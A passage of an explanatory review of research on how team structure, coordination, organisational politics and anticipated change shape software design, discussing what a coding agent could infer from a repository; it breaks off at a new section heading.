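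They concede that modules also limit unintended interactions, make verification easier and allow parts to change separately. Those benefits don't depend on anyone's memory, and an agent can still read the code behind an interface without writing code that depends on its details. Agents also have limited attention. Practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* found that loading more of a repository could obscure the relevant parts.

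An experiment in *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) is relevant to whether agents have coordination problems of their own. Agents wrote Python classes, which are units of code that combine data with the functions that use it. For each of 51 classes, either one agent wrote all the functions or two agents wrote half each without communicating, and a program joined the halves. The halves would work together only if both stored the data in the same way. To provoke disagreement, Chacón Sartori told one agent in the pair to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries, which file each item under a label. The single agent could see the code that sets up the data, but the pair could not. Chacón Sartori also varied how detailed the specification was.

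| Specification | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full description with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full description without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified description | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and inputs of functions only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

A fuller specification helped both the single agent and the pair, but the pair stayed about 30 percentage points behind at every level of detail. A smaller model gave similar results. A follow-up test measured the effects of dividing the work and hiding the set-up code separately. Dividing the work lowered the score by 16 points even when both agents could see that code, and hiding the code lowered a single agent's score by 11 points.

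Chacón Sartori attributes the 16 points to the difficulty of producing compatible code without shared decisions. However, the two agents kept their conflicting instructions in the follow-up, and no condition paired agents without them, so the figure partly reflects a conflict that the experiment created. In another test, a third agent tried to merge the two halves. It passed 53% of the tests with the barest specification and 89% with the full one, which matched a single agent's score. Giving it a report of the conflicts between the halves did not help. But with the full specification, the merging agent could have written the class from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents can reconcile each other's work.

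The experiment still partly answers the objection, because human memory cannot explain why two agents with separate information made incompatible assumptions. Conway would expect such incompatibility between groups that do not communicate. Mirroring might therefore persist where a company divides work among agents and weaken where a single agent does all of it. The effect is unlikely to be the same size in real projects, because the classes were small, the models date from 2025, and the paired agents could not read each other's code or run tests as working coding agents can.

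### Agents in an organisation of people

Some systems divide work among agents by imitating a company. ChatDev gives agents roles such as chief officer, programmer and tester, and has them pass the work along in conversation. Wang and colleagues call this a "phantom bureaucracy". They imagine a user making a vague request, which an AI product manager turns into a detailed specification by inventing what is missing. An AI developer then builds it faithfully, and an AI tester confirms that it works. In a human company, someone who remembered past decisions might have objected at the start. Wang and colleagues accept that familiar roles help people see who is accountable, but they would prefer agents to coordinate through the repository. For example, a temporary fix would carry a marker that fades once the fix is no longer needed. Their argument relies on reasoning and invented examples, so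 it doesn't show how often company-like teams of agents fail in this way.

Even if one agent writes everything, people who belong to teams still have to accept the result. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that wants to distinguish orders that customers cancelled from orders that expired unpaid. Agents can quickly make the change throughout the code, but the people responsible for orders and for payments must agree on what happens if a payment arrives after an order has expired. Human attention is still scarce in this example, but it is now needed to decide what the code should do rather than to write it.

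Agents may also create dependencies that nobody has agreed to. A human developer who wanted to read Billing's tables would probably have asked someone in Billing what the columns meant, and Billing would have heard about the plan. An agent may be able to work out the columns from the code, in which case Billing would not hear about it. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) warns that an unclear handoff in an organisation can become a hidden dependency in its system. It recommends stating who owns each part, what others can rely on it to do and how quickly it may change.

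Wang and Liu propose extending Conway's law to cover such cases. They hypothesise an "augmented Conway effect", in which software structure depends not only on who talks to whom but also on how people delegate work to agents and what context the agents rely on. To test this, researchers would map the communication, delegation and context networks onto the same set of modules, then compare them with technical dependencies and with co-change (files altered together in past commits). The hypothesis fails if the delegation and context networks explain nothing beyond what human communication does. Wang and Liu have not run the test. For Billing and Reporting, researchers would use it to check whether the code becomes entangled because the two teams talk or because the same agent works for both.

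## Coordination needs and actual coordination: socio-technical congruence

Most of the mirroring evidence compares whole organisations with whole systems, while socio-technical congruence applies the same idea to pairs of people. Two people have a coordination requirement when their tasks depend on each other, and congruence is the share of these pairs who actually coordinate. Researchers have compared congruence with how long tasks take and how often software fails, which is a more direct test of whether a poor fit between people and code does harm. Studies inside companies mostly find a link, while studies of open-source projects find a weaker one or none.

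### How to calculate congruence

*Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) starts the calculation with two tables. T_A shows who works on which files, and T_D shows which files depend on each other. Suppose Ana edits files 1 and 2, Ben edits file 3 and Cleo edits file 4. Files 1 and 3 depend on each other, and so do files 2 and 4.

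| T_A | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| T_D | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| File 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| File 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Treating the tables as matrices, the coordination requirements are

C_R = T_A × T_D × T_Aᵀ

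where T_Aᵀ is T_A with its rows and columns swapped. The first multiplication gives the files that each person's work could affect: files 3 and 4 for Ana, file 1 for Ben and file 2 for Cleo. The second replaces those files with the people who edit them.

| C_R | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ana must therefore coordinate with Ben and with Cleo, but Ben and Cleo don't need to coordinate with each other. Another table, C_A, records who actually coordinated. Congruence is the fraction of non-zero cells in C_R that are also non-zero in C_A. Each pair appears twice, so C_R has four non-zero cells. If only Ana and Ben talk, two of those four are also non-zero in C_A, and congruence is 0.5.

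A conversation between Ben and Cleo would leave the score unchanged, because the formula counts only coordination that a dependency requires. It also gives every requirement the same weight. In real data the cells of T_D hold counts, but a link that appeared once in the project's history weighs as much as one that appeared fifty times. The team's score of 0.5 also doesn't show that Cleo is the one nobody has spoken to. Wagstrom and Herbsleb's *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* proposed two ways of calculating the measure for one person at a time. Counting only each person's own requirements would give Ben 1, Ana 0.5 and Cleo 0.

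### Which dependencies to count

The result depends heavily on which dependencies go into T_D. Researchers can fill the table with calls and shared data, or with co-change, which counts how often developers changed two files for the same task. A search for calls would miss the link between the online shop's checkout page and its warehouse program, which both assume prices are in pence. The change history might show the link if developers had ever changed both together.

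In earlier research with Kathleen Carley (2008), Cataldo and Herbsleb found that co-change predicted coordination needs much better than calls and shared data did. They suggest that co-change captures relationships of meaning between pieces of code. A coding agent can find co-change in the commit history, which it can read as easily as the code. But new files have no history, and renaming something throughout the codebase makes many unrelated files appear to depend on each other.

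### Tests at two companies

Cataldo and Herbsleb calculated congruence for two large projects, a data storage product and a system built into cars. The storage project had 114 developers in eight teams at three North American sites, and the data covered 39 months. The car project had 380 developers in 37 teams at eight sites in Europe and India, and the data covered 65 months. Both companies kept records linking each commit to a modification request, which is a unit of work such as fixing a fault or adding a feature.

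To measure actual coordination in both projects, the researchers counted two people as coordinating if they belonged to the same team (structural congruence) or worked at the same site (geographical congruence). Sharing a team or site gives people an opportunity to talk but isn't evidence that they did. For the storage project, the researchers also had written exchanges, so they counted pairs who had both commented on the same request in the tracking system, and three raters read chat logs to see who had discussed each task.

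Requests with higher structural or geographical congruence took less time to resolve in both projects. The comparison controlled for the size of the change, the teams' workload, the developers' experience and whether the developers worked at different sites. Each kind of congruence had a fairly small effect on its own, but together they ranked second among the factors that shortened resolution time in the storage project and third in the car project, behind experience.

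To study failures, the researchers estimated the probability that developers would later have to change a file to fix a defect found in the field. Such defects are rare in the car project because they can force a recall, so the researchers used defects found in integration and system testing there instead.

| | Storage project | Car project |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest structural congruence | 0.156 and 0.421 | 0.009 and 0.891 |
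| Fall in a file's estimated failure probability between the two | 18.6% | 7.6% |

These effects are modest for a move from the worst observed value to the best. The structure of the dependencies mattered more. One control variable, clustering, measured how much the files that change with a given file also change with each other. Going from the lowest to the highest clustering reduced the estimated probability by 71.6% in the storage project and 90.4% in the car project. If these associations are causal, how a designer arranges dependencies may matter more for failures than whether the affected people share a team.

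The results also suggest that a plan of who needs to talk to whom goes out of date. In an average month, a developer on the storage project had about 27 coordination requirements, three of them new, and a developer on the car project had about 26, five of them new. In some months, new requirements made up more than 30% of the total. Structural congruence fell over both projects because new dependencies tended to cross team boundaries. In the storage project, the 18 developers who made half of all the changes became good at reaching the right people through chat and the tracking system. The other developers never reached high congruence through either. An agent that relied on the original team structure would therefore understand the organisation less well as the project went on.

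### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) used Microsoft's reporting lines instead of individual coordination requirements. It combined the version history of Windows Vista with Microsoft's staff records, and tried to predict which of the system's 3,404 binaries (the program files that make it up) would be prone to failure in the first six months after release. The binaries were built from more than 50 million lines of code.

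They described each binary with eight measures. Three were counts of its edits, the engineers who had made them, and those engineers who had since left the company. The other five described how the work was spread across the organisation. One, for example, was the level of the manager whose staff had made more than 75% of the edits. The lower this manager was in the hierarchy, the more concentrated the responsibility, and the fewer failures the researchers expected.

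They then compared these measures with five kinds of technical measure. In the table, precision is the share of the binaries the model flagged as failure-prone that actually were, and recall is the share of all failure-prone binaries that it flagged.

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
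| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Technical dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests exercise | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model did best on both counts. Nagappan and colleagues also built the model on a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 50 times, with almost the same accuracy. However, the organisational model and the model of code changes both include the number of edits, so the table doesn't isolate what the reporting lines contributed. All eight measures improved the prediction, which suggests that the reporting lines added something. But the study covers a single, exceptionally large product.

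An agent with only the repository could count edits and the people who made them, but it could not tell who had left the company or who reported to whom. Nagappan and colleagues got that information from staff records.

### Code ownership

Code ownership is easier to measure, because it requires only the history of who changed what. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied it in Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't touch my code! Examining the effects of ownership on software quality* (2011). They defined a minor contributor as someone who had made less than 5% of the changes to a component, and ownership as the share made by its most active contributor. Both measures were related to faults before release and failures after it. Components with more minor contributors had more faults, possibly because people who seldom work on a component know less about it.

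An agent could use this as a simple warning if it held everywhere. For example, the invoice export might lead Reporting's developers to change Billing's code occasionally, making each of them a minor contributor there. But the evidence outside Microsoft is much weaker. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*. Even in the most favourable version of the test, fewer than half of the projects showed a significant correlation between ownership and faults. Module size was usually a better guide to faults. In one project, part of the Eclipse programming environment, the correlation between minor contributors and faults dropped from 0.77 to 0.47 once the researchers allowed for size.

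Some of that weakness might have come from poor data, since developers often fail to record which commits fix bugs. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the usefulness of ownership metrics in open-source software projects*, therefore chose seven new projects in six programming languages and identified the bug fixes by reading the commits. This time they found a relationship between ownership and bugs, but ownership added little to a prediction that already used the number of lines, recent changes and developers.

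Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, found the correlation again at Microsoft, in Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They studied individual files and folders, which a team can reorganise more easily than whole binaries. When they used ownership to predict which files had bugs, 74% of the flagged files had at least one, but the predictions caught only 38% of all files with bugs. For folders, the figures were 76% and 60%.

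The difference between Microsoft and the open-source projects may be real, since a company can hold a team responsible for a component, whereas volunteers contribute where they like. But the studies also used different units of code and counted bugs differently, so they can't establish why their results differ.

### People who never edit a file

The congruence formula includes only people who have technical tasks. In the invoice example, the auditors never edit code, so they have no row in T_A and no coordination requirement with anyone. Reporting and Billing could therefore get a perfect score even if nobody had asked the auditors about the log.

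Damian, Helms and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Domain Knowledge and Cross-Functional Communication in Socio-Technical Coordination*, tried to include such people. They studied two projects at a large multinational company, one maintaining a shipping application and the other a varied collection of business applications. They used dependencies between requirements, the statements of what the software must do, instead of dependencies between files. They treated two people as needing to coordinate if they worked on related requirements, whether as analysts, developers or testers. The researchers spent three months on site and used a survey to find out who had talked to whom, which let them count phone calls and face-to-face conversations.

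Congruence was 0.64 in the shipping project and 0.58 in the other, so people in each project left more than a third of the coordination requirements unmet. Communication links that the requirements did not predict made up 21% of all links in the shipping project and 38% in the other, and some involved people with no assigned task in the work under study. Some of these links formed because team members sought out people who knew the business and understood what the users needed. Those people often connected groups that would not otherwise have talked.

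Official channels explained another part. In the second project, headquarters required developers and testers to communicate through their team leaders, but more than half of the communication links were back channels, which an agent relying on the official structure would have missed.

Both projects finished on time and within budget, which shows that a team can leave many of the calculated requirements unmet and still deliver. Some of those requirements may not have needed a conversation, for instance because a written specification was enough. However, two successful projects can't show that congruence is unimportant.

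Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011), in *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?*, applied the congruence measure to an IBM project with 151 developers at seven sites, to study whether the project's builds (attempts to assemble everyone's code into a working program) succeeded. In his dissertation, *The study of socio-technical coordination using a socio-technical congruence model* (2011), Kwan criticised existing versions of the measure for ignoring the size of the gaps between people. He also wanted a way to represent people who join the discussion without a technical task, such as the auditors.

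### When people talk because the work is hard

The newest large study found that congruence can be associated with less reliable delivery. *Development Bursts, Socio-Technical Congruence, and Delivery Reliability in Distributed Open-Source Software Projects* (Adaba, 2026) examined 45,981 bursts in 6,401 GitHub projects. A burst is a period in which a project receives unusually many commits by its own standards. Congruence was the share of developers with linked pull requests (proposed changes) who also communicated during the burst. Delivery reliability combined how quickly a project resolved issues, how many it closed, and how many it closed for each new one opened.

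In the raw data, congruence and reliability had a weak positive correlation (0.113). When Adaba compared bursts within the same project and controlled for the intensity and complexity of the work, the team's experience and size, and the number of issues, the relationship became negative, with a coefficient of −0.137. He suggests that developers talk more when the work is difficult, and that difficult work takes longer to deliver. If so, high congruence is partly a sign that the work is difficult.

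Adaba checked whether congruence in one burst predicted reliability in the next and found that it did not, in either direction. The negative result is therefore no reason to discourage developers from talking. The reliability measure is also rough, because it tracks the flow of issues rather than whether the software worked, and the study used GitHub data although some developers will have talked elsewhere.

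Adaba also cites an earlier null result from Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021), *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*. According to Adaba, they found no significant correlation between their own version of congruence and either bugs or churn (the amount of code that developers change) across 25 large open-source projects.

### What the correlations leave open

All of these studies observed projects without changing anything in them, so each result has several possible explanations. Poor coordination may cause failures, but a component's difficulty may also explain why it attracts many developers, crosses several teams and fails often. Statistical controls for size and complexity reduce this problem, but they can't remove the effect of difficulty that nobody has measured. Accurate prediction doesn't show that poor coordination causes failures either, because the Vista model could identify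 failure-prone binaries very well even if reorganising the staff would not have prevented any failures.

An experiment could separate these explanations. A company could randomly choose half of its tasks, tell the developers on those tasks whose work they are about to affect, and compare delays and faults with the other half. Tools that could display this information existed when Cataldo and Herbsleb wrote, but the two reported that nobody had yet evaluated the tools' effect on coordination.

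The congruence studies measure whether people coordinate around existing dependencies, whereas a designer decides which dependencies to create. The studies make it plausible that a design is better if its dependencies connect people who already work together, but none of them compared two designs for the same feature. They support the premise that team structure affects how software projects turn out, at least in companies, but do not show how often it should change a designer's choice.

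### What an agent could compute

An agent with access to a repository could calculate half of the measure.

| Input | Usual source | Available to an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Who edits which files | Commit history | Yes |
| Which files change together | Commit history | Yes, if the files are old enough |
| Teams, managers and departures | Staff records | Seldom |
| Written discussion | Reviews, tickets and chat | In part |
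| Meetings, calls and conversations | Usually no record | No |

The first two rows are enough to build C_R, the table of who needs to coordinate. Even these need careful interpretation once agents write much of the code. If a developer approves an agent's change without studying it, she may appear in the history as someone who knows a file she has barely read.

The agent could also use the calculation before it chooses a design. For the direct read of Billing's database, it would add a dependency between the export and the file that defines Billing's tables. The formula would then pair whoever maintains the export with everyone who edits that file. For the design that uses Billing's interface, the formula would pair the export's maintainers with the interface's maintainers. The agent has to add these dependencies itself, because co-change can't reveal a dependency that doesn't exist yet.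 It could then give the manager both lists of names along with the code.

A coding agent usually could not calculate C_A, the table of who actually coordinates. Review comments might show no exchanges between developers in Reporting and Billing for months. They may have stopped talking after the outage, or they may sit at neighbouring desks and talk in person.

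## Power and politics in design decisions

Reporting and Billing could talk every day and still disagree about the invoice export, because Reporting wants a working button soon and Billing wants to keep control of its tables. A record of who talks to whom would not reveal this conflict. Research on such conflicts is mostly case studies, which describe in detail how a conflict shaped a system but can't show how often that happens.

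### What counts as politics

Maiden (2012) writes in *Politics Are Inescapable* that people who work on software requirements agree that politics greatly affects their work, but that few can define it. Here, organisational politics means using influence to get a preferred outcome when people's interests differ.

*Power and Politics in Requirements Engineering* (Milne and Maiden, 2012) describes power partly as the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not, and partly as the ability to set the agenda. A department head who decides what a meeting will discuss can defeat a proposal by leaving it off the agenda. Formal authority is the only source of power that an organisation chart shows, but power can also come from expertise, personal qualities, or the ability to reward and punish.

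A designer can learn from the team structure that the billing team owns a database. Politics concerns how that team will react if someone tries to take the database away. Political opposition also differs from a simple mistake. If the billing team opposes a design because it wrongly believes the design is slow, a speed test should settle the matter. But if the team objects because it would lose control, it will probably ignore the test result and raise another objection. People often give technical reasons for political objections, so it can be hard to tell whether an objection is political until someone has fixed the technical fault.

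### The accountants' database

That happened in the best-known case in this field. In *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, Markus (1980) used interviews and company documents to reconstruct the history of two management information systems (MIS), which give managers figures about the business.

The first, called FIS, collected financial data at a chemical and energy company. Before FIS, accountants in each division stored their own transactions as they liked and sent summaries to the corporate accountants at headquarters, so the divisions could explain away anything unusual before headquarters saw it. FIS put every transaction into one database that the corporate accountants controlled and could search at any time.

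The company could have made this design decision differently. The software it bought kept separate data for each division, as the old arrangement had. A team from corporate accounting and data processing spent more than two and a half years modifying it to use a single database. The official reason was to use modern database techniques. Interviewees said another reason was that the head of corporate accounting suspected the divisions of hiding things and was a rival of the chemical divisions' chief accountant, who supplied all his data.

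FIS started in 1975, and the divisional accountants resisted it. One division kept its old ledgers alongside the new system for two years, doing twice the work, until someone carried the ledgers away.

Markus considered two other explanations. FIS had technical faults, including frequent breakdowns and awkward data entry, but the company had fixed most of them by March 1978. About a year later, the divisional accountants grudgingly accepted FIS for balance sheets and taxes but still resisted using it to work out which products made money. The designers had also left the accountants out of the early work, and people may resist a system they had no part in designing. Markus replied that leaving them out was itself political, because people who want a design to shift power have a reason to exclude those who would lose it.

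The 1983 version of *Power, politics, and MIS implementation* sets out three theories of resistance, which attribute it to the users, to poor system design, or to the interaction between particular design features and the organisation. The article uses a case study to argue for the interaction theory.

### A plant that kept its own system

In Markus's other case, a manufacturer wanted one production system for two plants. The Athens plant cast metal parts and the Capital City plant finished them. Athens scrapped about 40% of its output and often delivered late, and the new system would have let others see this. Managers invited both plants to help design it, so exclusion can't explain Athens's later resistance, but Athens showed little interest. Athens kept running its own system and entered data into the new one only to satisfy headquarters, whose figures became steadily less accurate.

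In 1978 a programmer changed the software so that Athens' inventory data went into the headquarters database first and from there into Athens' old programs. Athens still got its familiar reports, and headquarters got its data. But the conflict continued when Athens declined to use the new system's production plan.

Athens' production controllers began using the plan in 1979, when orders had picked up. Markus interpreted this as a gain in power, since the plan helped them cope with uncertainty. But they may have had too many products to keep track of in their heads. A theory is hard to refute if it explains both refusing a system and adopting it as a pursuit of power. Markus herself called the evidence from two cases little more than suggestive.

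### The Taurus project

Politics can also stop a system from being finished. In March 1993 the London Stock Exchange cancelled Taurus, a system for settling share trades, after more than six years of development. The Exchange had spent $130 million and securities firms another $600 million, and no module was in use.

Bergman, King and Lyytinen, in *Large-Scale Requirements Analysis Revisited* (2002), attribute much of this failure to disagreement about whom Taurus should serve. The Exchange, the Bank of England and large investors all backed the project and behaved as if they agreed on its principles, though they did not. Each new conflict led to new requirements, which caused further conflicts.

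Bergman and colleagues argue that backers often avoid a dispute by stating a project's goals so abstractly that everyone can accept them. The designers then gain undue influence, because only they work at a level of detail that forces a choice. A coding agent given such a goal would have the same influence, and it might not know that the goal was vague because two departments couldn't agree on anything more precise. Political disputes also tend to show up as endless change requests, which an agent reading old tickets could mistake for indecision.

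Taurus alone can't show how much politics mattered, because the project also used untried technology and had poor financial controls. Bergman and colleagues based their analysis on an earlier account by Drummond.

### Budgets, vetoes, blame and promises

Control of data was the main issue in both of Markus's cases, but politics can also affect a system's budget. Bergman and colleagues report that supporters of a system often understate its cost to get it approved, so the designers have to deliver all the promised functions with only part of the money they need. They add that if someone with a veto refuses to compromise, the organisation must give that person the project, take away the veto, or abandon the work. A designer who doesn't know about the veto may spend months on a system that can't go live.

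Fear of blame can affect how much detail a database stores. One plant manager told Markus that he didn't mind if headquarters judged his plant on the total value of its output, but he feared being judged on each product separately, because the sales department might sell a different mix from the one it had forecast. Storing figures by product would have exposed him to blame for the sales department's forecast.

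Promises to customers can also shape design decisions. Suppose a salesperson has promised a large client that its old file format will work for three more years, but nobody has told the developers. The code for that format looks like clutter, so an agent tidying the program may delete it and break the promise.

### Who makes the decisions

Job titles are a poor guide to who influences a design. Borowa, Nowak and Nowak (2026), in *Hidden or Formal Architects*, surveyed 54 practitioners from different companies and interviewed seven of them. Only 16 of the 54 had a formal architect in their team, but 21 said that an architect frequently or always took part in design decisions, so some teams probably treat a colleague without the title as their architect. Clients and upper management usually stayed out of these decisions, but for each group, at least one respondent said that it always took part.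 The researchers recruited people through social media and two careers fairs in Warsaw, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 practitioners and academics. The group agreed that people should keep responsibility for architectural decisions, and the report notes that AI does not know a company's constraints, strategic goals or its teams' skills. One participant, speaking as a lawyer, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". These are opinions, mostly from academics, and the group did not test what an agent could find out. But because a company can't punish an agent, as the lawyer's remark implies, the blame for the agent's design will fall on a person, who may want a more cautious design than the agent would choose.

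### Why people leave politics out of the record

Some political facts go unrecorded so that people can deny them later. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, take an example from the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers. A manager who reports a serious problem to the boss may make the boss look negligent for missing it, so the manager mentions it informally to others until the right people know and nobody is on record as having raised it.

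Vagueness can also be useful to the people in an agreement, as it was to the backers of Taurus, though it can cost their organisations money. A document that stated exactly whom the system would serve might have ended the backers' coalition, but it might also have saved a great deal of money.

Recording a conflict can also harm the person who records it. A former manager of the Capital City plant once gave his boss bad news and saw it used against him. Afterwards he allowed new accounting reports only grudgingly and told his staff not to mention them to headquarters. Milne and Maiden warn that an analyst who tries to uncover politics may simply stir up trouble, including for the analyst. *Modelling the Political Context in Requirements Engineering* (Siadati, Wernick and Veneziano, 2019) proposes a notation for showing how an organisation really operates, including its power and politics.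 If a team kept such a diagram where its coding agent could read it, the people shown in it could probably read it too.

People therefore withhold some of this knowledge on purpose, so giving an agent more documents may not help and may even mislead it. Milne and Maiden point out that reports written after a project may hide its conflicts or exaggerate one group's contribution. In the FIS case, the official plan discussed database techniques but didn't mention the rivalry.

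But people do sometimes write politics down. In August 1977 a senior corporate accountant wrote that one division's entire financial staff was hostile to FIS and would never accept it. Asking people who holds power can also work. Milne and Maiden cite the organisation theorist Jeffrey Pfeffer, who found that people in an organisation tend to agree about who is important in it, although the most powerful have the least reason to answer.

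### How AI models handle politics they are told about

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models can write tactful emails. In their game, the player is a human resources officer who must resolve five awkward situations, such as refusing a valued new employee a private office. GPT-4o judged whether each email succeeded. People passed 23.5% of the time, and the two best models passed 48% and 54% of the time. When ten models compared the emails, the stronger models preferred more tactful emails than the weaker models did.

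The judge's preferences may explain part of the models' lead over people. The game also gives the writer much of the context. In the private-office scenario, the writer knows from the start what the employee wants and why the company will refuse. The result suggests that models can handle a delicate situation once someone has described it, but not that they would notice one while editing code.

Knowing about a conflict may also make a model too cautious. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), five leading models played a chief executive who had to move resources between parts of a company after hearing four advisers with conflicting views. The models could nearly always produce a valid plan, but their decisions became more moderate the more deeply they engaged with the conflict. Moderation is sometimes wise, but partly merging two software systems can be worse than merging them fully or leaving them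 separate.

### Two address services

Suppose the online shop's Delivery and Marketing teams each run a service that stores customers' addresses. Both teams used Marketing's service until Marketing changed the address format just before a sale and hundreds of parcels went astray. Delivery then built its own service and has refused to depend on Marketing ever since. Marketing thinks Delivery overreacted and ignores its requests.

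A manager in Marketing asks a coding agent to remove duplicated code. The agent finds two services that do nearly the same job and proposes moving everything into Marketing's service, which has better tests. This is a good design based on the evidence in the repository, because the company would fix each bug only once and customers would no longer have two addresses on file.

The agent might produce a better design if it doesn't know about the quarrel, because code written around a quarrel can last for decades, long after the quarrel has faded. Everyone in the two teams may have stopped noticing the problems the duplication causes, or may be afraid to mention them, and an outsider with no stake can point them out. A designer who takes every grievance into account may also end up protecting whoever complains the loudest.

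The reply is that a design fails if no team will maintain it. Delivery could keep a hidden copy of the addresses, much as the division at the chemical company kept its ledgers, and the shop would still have two sets. If Delivery did switch, the first late-night fault would start an argument about who should fix it.

Markus's cases partly support both sides. FIS survived years of resistance and did much of what headquarters wanted, so opposition doesn't always defeat a design. Markus expected people to resist less when power moves to their superiors than when it moves to their equals. The merger is therefore more likely to last if a manager above both teams orders it, names an owner and pays for the upkeep. Without such an order, the agent could propose that each team keep its own service and a program copy changes between them, which is closer to the Athens compromise. The shop would still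 pay to run two services, but customers' addresses would match.

An agent that knew about the quarrel could predict that Delivery won't rely on Marketing's service without deciding who was to blame for the lost parcels. The agent that doesn't know about it unknowingly sides with Marketing, because its merger gives Marketing control of the addresses. Milne and Maiden make a similar point about human analysts, who may see themselves as neutral while others see them as working for whoever employs them.

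The Marketing manager's request may also serve Marketing better than it serves the shop. Similarly, the single database in FIS helped the head of corporate accounting against a rival, but it also made it much easier to combine the accounts of many divisions, which had become almost impossible by hand. A request can be self-interested and still be good for the organisation, so the agent can't tell whether the merger is good for the shop by guessing at the manager's motives. It can say in its proposal that the merger would put Marketing in charge of data that Delivery depends on, and that Delivery should see the plan before anyone carries it out.

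## Future business pressure and designing for change

Delivery and Marketing could agree on who owns the customers' addresses and still choose a design that fails next year, for instance if the shop starts selling abroad and the addresses have no country field. Designers usually prepare for such changes by making some parts of a system easy to alter, but this takes work, so they have to guess which parts will need it. A coding agent has less to base that guess on than someone who has seen the company's plans.

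### Parnas's rule

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The first design has a module for each step (input, rotation, sorting and output) and one that runs the others in turn. These modules share tables in memory. In the second design, each module hides a design decision from the others. For example, only the code inside the line-storage module depends on how the text is stored, and the other modules call its functions to get a character.

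Parnas then listed five decisions that might change and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the rotations instead of storing them in full | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
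| Sorting the whole list at once | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Parnas's closing rule is to start with a list of difficult decisions and "design decisions which are likely to change", as quoted in *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (2016), a blog post about his paper. Each module should then hide one of these decisions from the other modules. Parnas called this information hiding.

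Developers need a forecast to apply the rule because no set of modules makes every change easy. If the index later had to show a page number for each line, they would have to change at least the input, storage and output code in either design. Parnas chose the five changes himself, so his comparison shows only that the second design copes with the changes he had in mind. He also missed one, a rotation module that produced the rotations already sorted. His design ruled this out by requiring the module to deliver them in a fixed order that no other module needed, which he called a design error. Leaving out that requirement would have had no drawback, so a design can sometimes be made more flexible without a trade-off.

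An experienced programmer could guess most of Parnas's list from their knowledge of computers, but whether a shop will start selling abroad depends on people who may never have seen its code.

### Modules as options

*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) gives three purposes of dividing a design into modules: to manage complexity, to let people work in parallel and to accommodate future uncertainty. For the third purpose, it treats a module as an option, which in finance is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. A team that can replace one module without touching the rest can try a new version and keep it only if it is better.

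According to Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, the value of a modular system is roughly the sum of its modules' net option values (NOV) minus the cost of creating the modular architecture (A):

V = NOV₁ + NOV₂ + … + NOVₙ − A

The architecture is worth paying for if V is positive. A module's option value depends on how widely the results of redesigning it could vary, how much each attempt costs, and how visible the module is to the rest of the system. A simplified formula for one module is

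NOV = σ × Q(k) − c × k − Z

where σ is the spread of possible results, k is the number of attempts, c is the cost of each attempt, and Z is the cost of adapting other modules that rely on this one's internals. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* defines Q(k) as the expected best outcome of k attempts made in parallel. Here it is measured in units of σ.

Suppose each attempt to rewrite the online shop's tax module is equally likely to produce a version worth 10 days of work more or 10 days less than the current one. The team can keep the current version if every attempt turns out worse. One attempt is worth 5 days on average. Two are worth 7.5, because there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt takes two days, two attempts have a net value of 3.5 days. If each version could be worth 20 days more or less instead of 10, the net value would be 11 days. But if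 other modules relied on the tax module's internals and the team had to spend four days adapting them, the original gain of 3.5 days would become a loss.

The team doesn't need to know in advance what the better version will look like. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, describe this as the usual argument that modular designs are easier to adapt. This makes forecasting easier, but somebody still has to estimate σ for each module, because the company pays for the architecture before it knows which options it will use. That estimate depends partly on business plans. If the shop intends to enter six more countries, for example, its tax rules have a large σ.

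### The case for waiting

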